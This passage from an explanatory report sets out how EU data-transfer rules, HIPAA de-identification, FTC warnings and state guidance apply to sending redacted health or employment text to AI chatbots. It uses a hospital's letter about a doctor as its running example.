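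If the framework no longer applied, an Irish hospital could still use standard contract terms approved by the Commission, but it would have to assess whether American law undermined them. It could also run an open model on its own computers. A European data centre would keep the text in Europe, though an American provider might still have to comply with orders from American authorities.

In its 2021 recommendations on such transfers, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted pseudonymisation as an effective extra safeguard if only the exporter has the additional information needed to re-identify people and foreign authorities cannot identify anyone by combining the data with what they already know. The redacted letter about Dr Calloway meets the first condition but fails the second. The EDPB could not envisage a technical measure that would protect people when a cloud service needs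 to read the data and foreign law gives the authorities excessive access. An ordinary hosted model needs readable text, so a hospital sending prompts to such a country could not rely on encrypting the connection.

### American health-privacy law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and the companies that handle patients' data for them. Even if the hospital were American, HIPAA would probably not cover the officer's letter, because the law excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer. Dr Calloway would have to rely on other laws, such as the confidentiality rules in disability law. HIPAA would apply if she were the hospital's patient and a nurse asked a chatbot to write to her about her treatment.

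The hospital would then need a business associate agreement with the provider. This contract limits how the provider may use the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud companies sign such agreements for some of their business services, but a nurse's private account would not have one. The US health department has said that a cloud company storing encrypted patient data needs an agreement even if it has no key, so a hospital using sealed hardware would probably need one too.

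De-identified data falls outside HIPAA, so a hospital that sends only such data does not need the agreement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, observes that the purpose of de-identification is legal rather than technical. HIPAA allows two methods. An expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier:

| Group | What the hospital must remove |
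|---|---|
| Personal details | Names, places smaller than a state (with an exception for the first three digits of some ZIP codes), and dates other than years (as well as ages over 89) |
| Contact details | Phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses |
| Identity and account numbers | Social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
| Vehicles, devices and internet use | Vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses |
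| Physical features | Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs |
| Anything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains. Privacy Filter's version of the officer's wording would not meet this standard, because it would leave in the town. Removing "Harrowmere" might not be enough either, because the health department's guidance says that an occupation can be a unique characteristic. Its example is a patient described as the current president of a named university, and the only paediatric cardiologist in a town is a similar case.

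HIPAA is more permissive about placeholders than EU law. A hospital may assign a code that lets it re-identify the patient, as long as the code is not based on information about the patient and the hospital does not reveal how to reverse it. "[PERSON_1]" meets those conditions if the table linking placeholders to names stays on the hospital's computer. The remaining text could then count as de-identified for the provider. Under the EDPB's draft, the same text would still be personal data because the hospital can reverse the replacement.

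The fixed list is easier to apply than a judgment about every possible reader, but a text can pass it and still identify someone. A patient's account of an unusual accident may contain none of the first 17 identifiers yet match a single news report. The account then breaks the rule if the hospital considers the accident a unique characteristic or knows that someone could connect the account to the patient.

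### The FTC and state advice

The FTC can act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers. In January 2024, its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to honour their promises about customers' data, including promises not to use it for training. In July 2024, the staff wrote that hashing does not make data anonymous. Hashing turns a value such as an email address into a fixed code, and a company can use that code to track one person across many records. The same concern would apply to a redaction tool that replaced a person's name with the same placeholder in every prompt.

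The agency also investigates providers directly. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean a company has broken the law.

Unlike the EDPB, California's privacy law makes a contract part of the legal test for de-identified data. A company must make sure that the data cannot reasonably be linked to a person, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. The contract does not replace the need to change the data.

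New York State's consumer protection division also told people on 9 November 2026 not to give chatbots their names, addresses, birth dates, account numbers, passwords, diagnoses or laboratory results (*New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots*, 2026). It suggested checking each service's privacy settings. The advice is aimed at people writing about themselves, and it is hard to comply with for anyone who wants help with a medical problem.

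The advice would work better on the officer's letter than many redaction tools would. Most detectors leave diagnoses in, but an officer who followed New York's list would delete the reference to cancer. A reader could still identify the doctor by searching for the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere, but would learn just that she was on sick leave.

### What regulators have said about redaction

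European law encourages redaction in general terms. The GDPR lists pseudonymisation as an example of a security measure, and its rule against using more data than necessary supports removing details that the model doesn't need. Neither provision specifies which software a hospital must use or how well it must work.

Hamburg's data protection authority gave more specific advice in a November 2023 checklist for chatbot users. It warned that deleting names and addresses from a prompt is not enough, because the context may still reveal who the text is about. Its example of a prompt to avoid was a request for a job reference for a customer adviser at a named car dealership. The request doesn't name the adviser, but a dealership may have only one or two. The officer's redacted letter has the same problem and also mentions an illness.

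The Danish regulator calls for technical measures, which could include redaction, but its statement does not mention redaction. New York advises users to leave details out and does not discuss software that would do this for them. None of this guidance sets a minimum recall or a maximum document leak rate. HIPAA's list of identifiers is the most precise standard. The hospital must remove every identifier on the list, so a detector that finds 95% of them does not produce de-identified text.

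A hospital that wants to rely on redaction therefore has to set its own standard and be able to defend it. Test results on its own documents would help, as would a record of which prompts it decided never to send. Without this evidence, it would struggle to show a regulator that its safeguards were adequate, because default redaction tools leave some personal data in most long documents.
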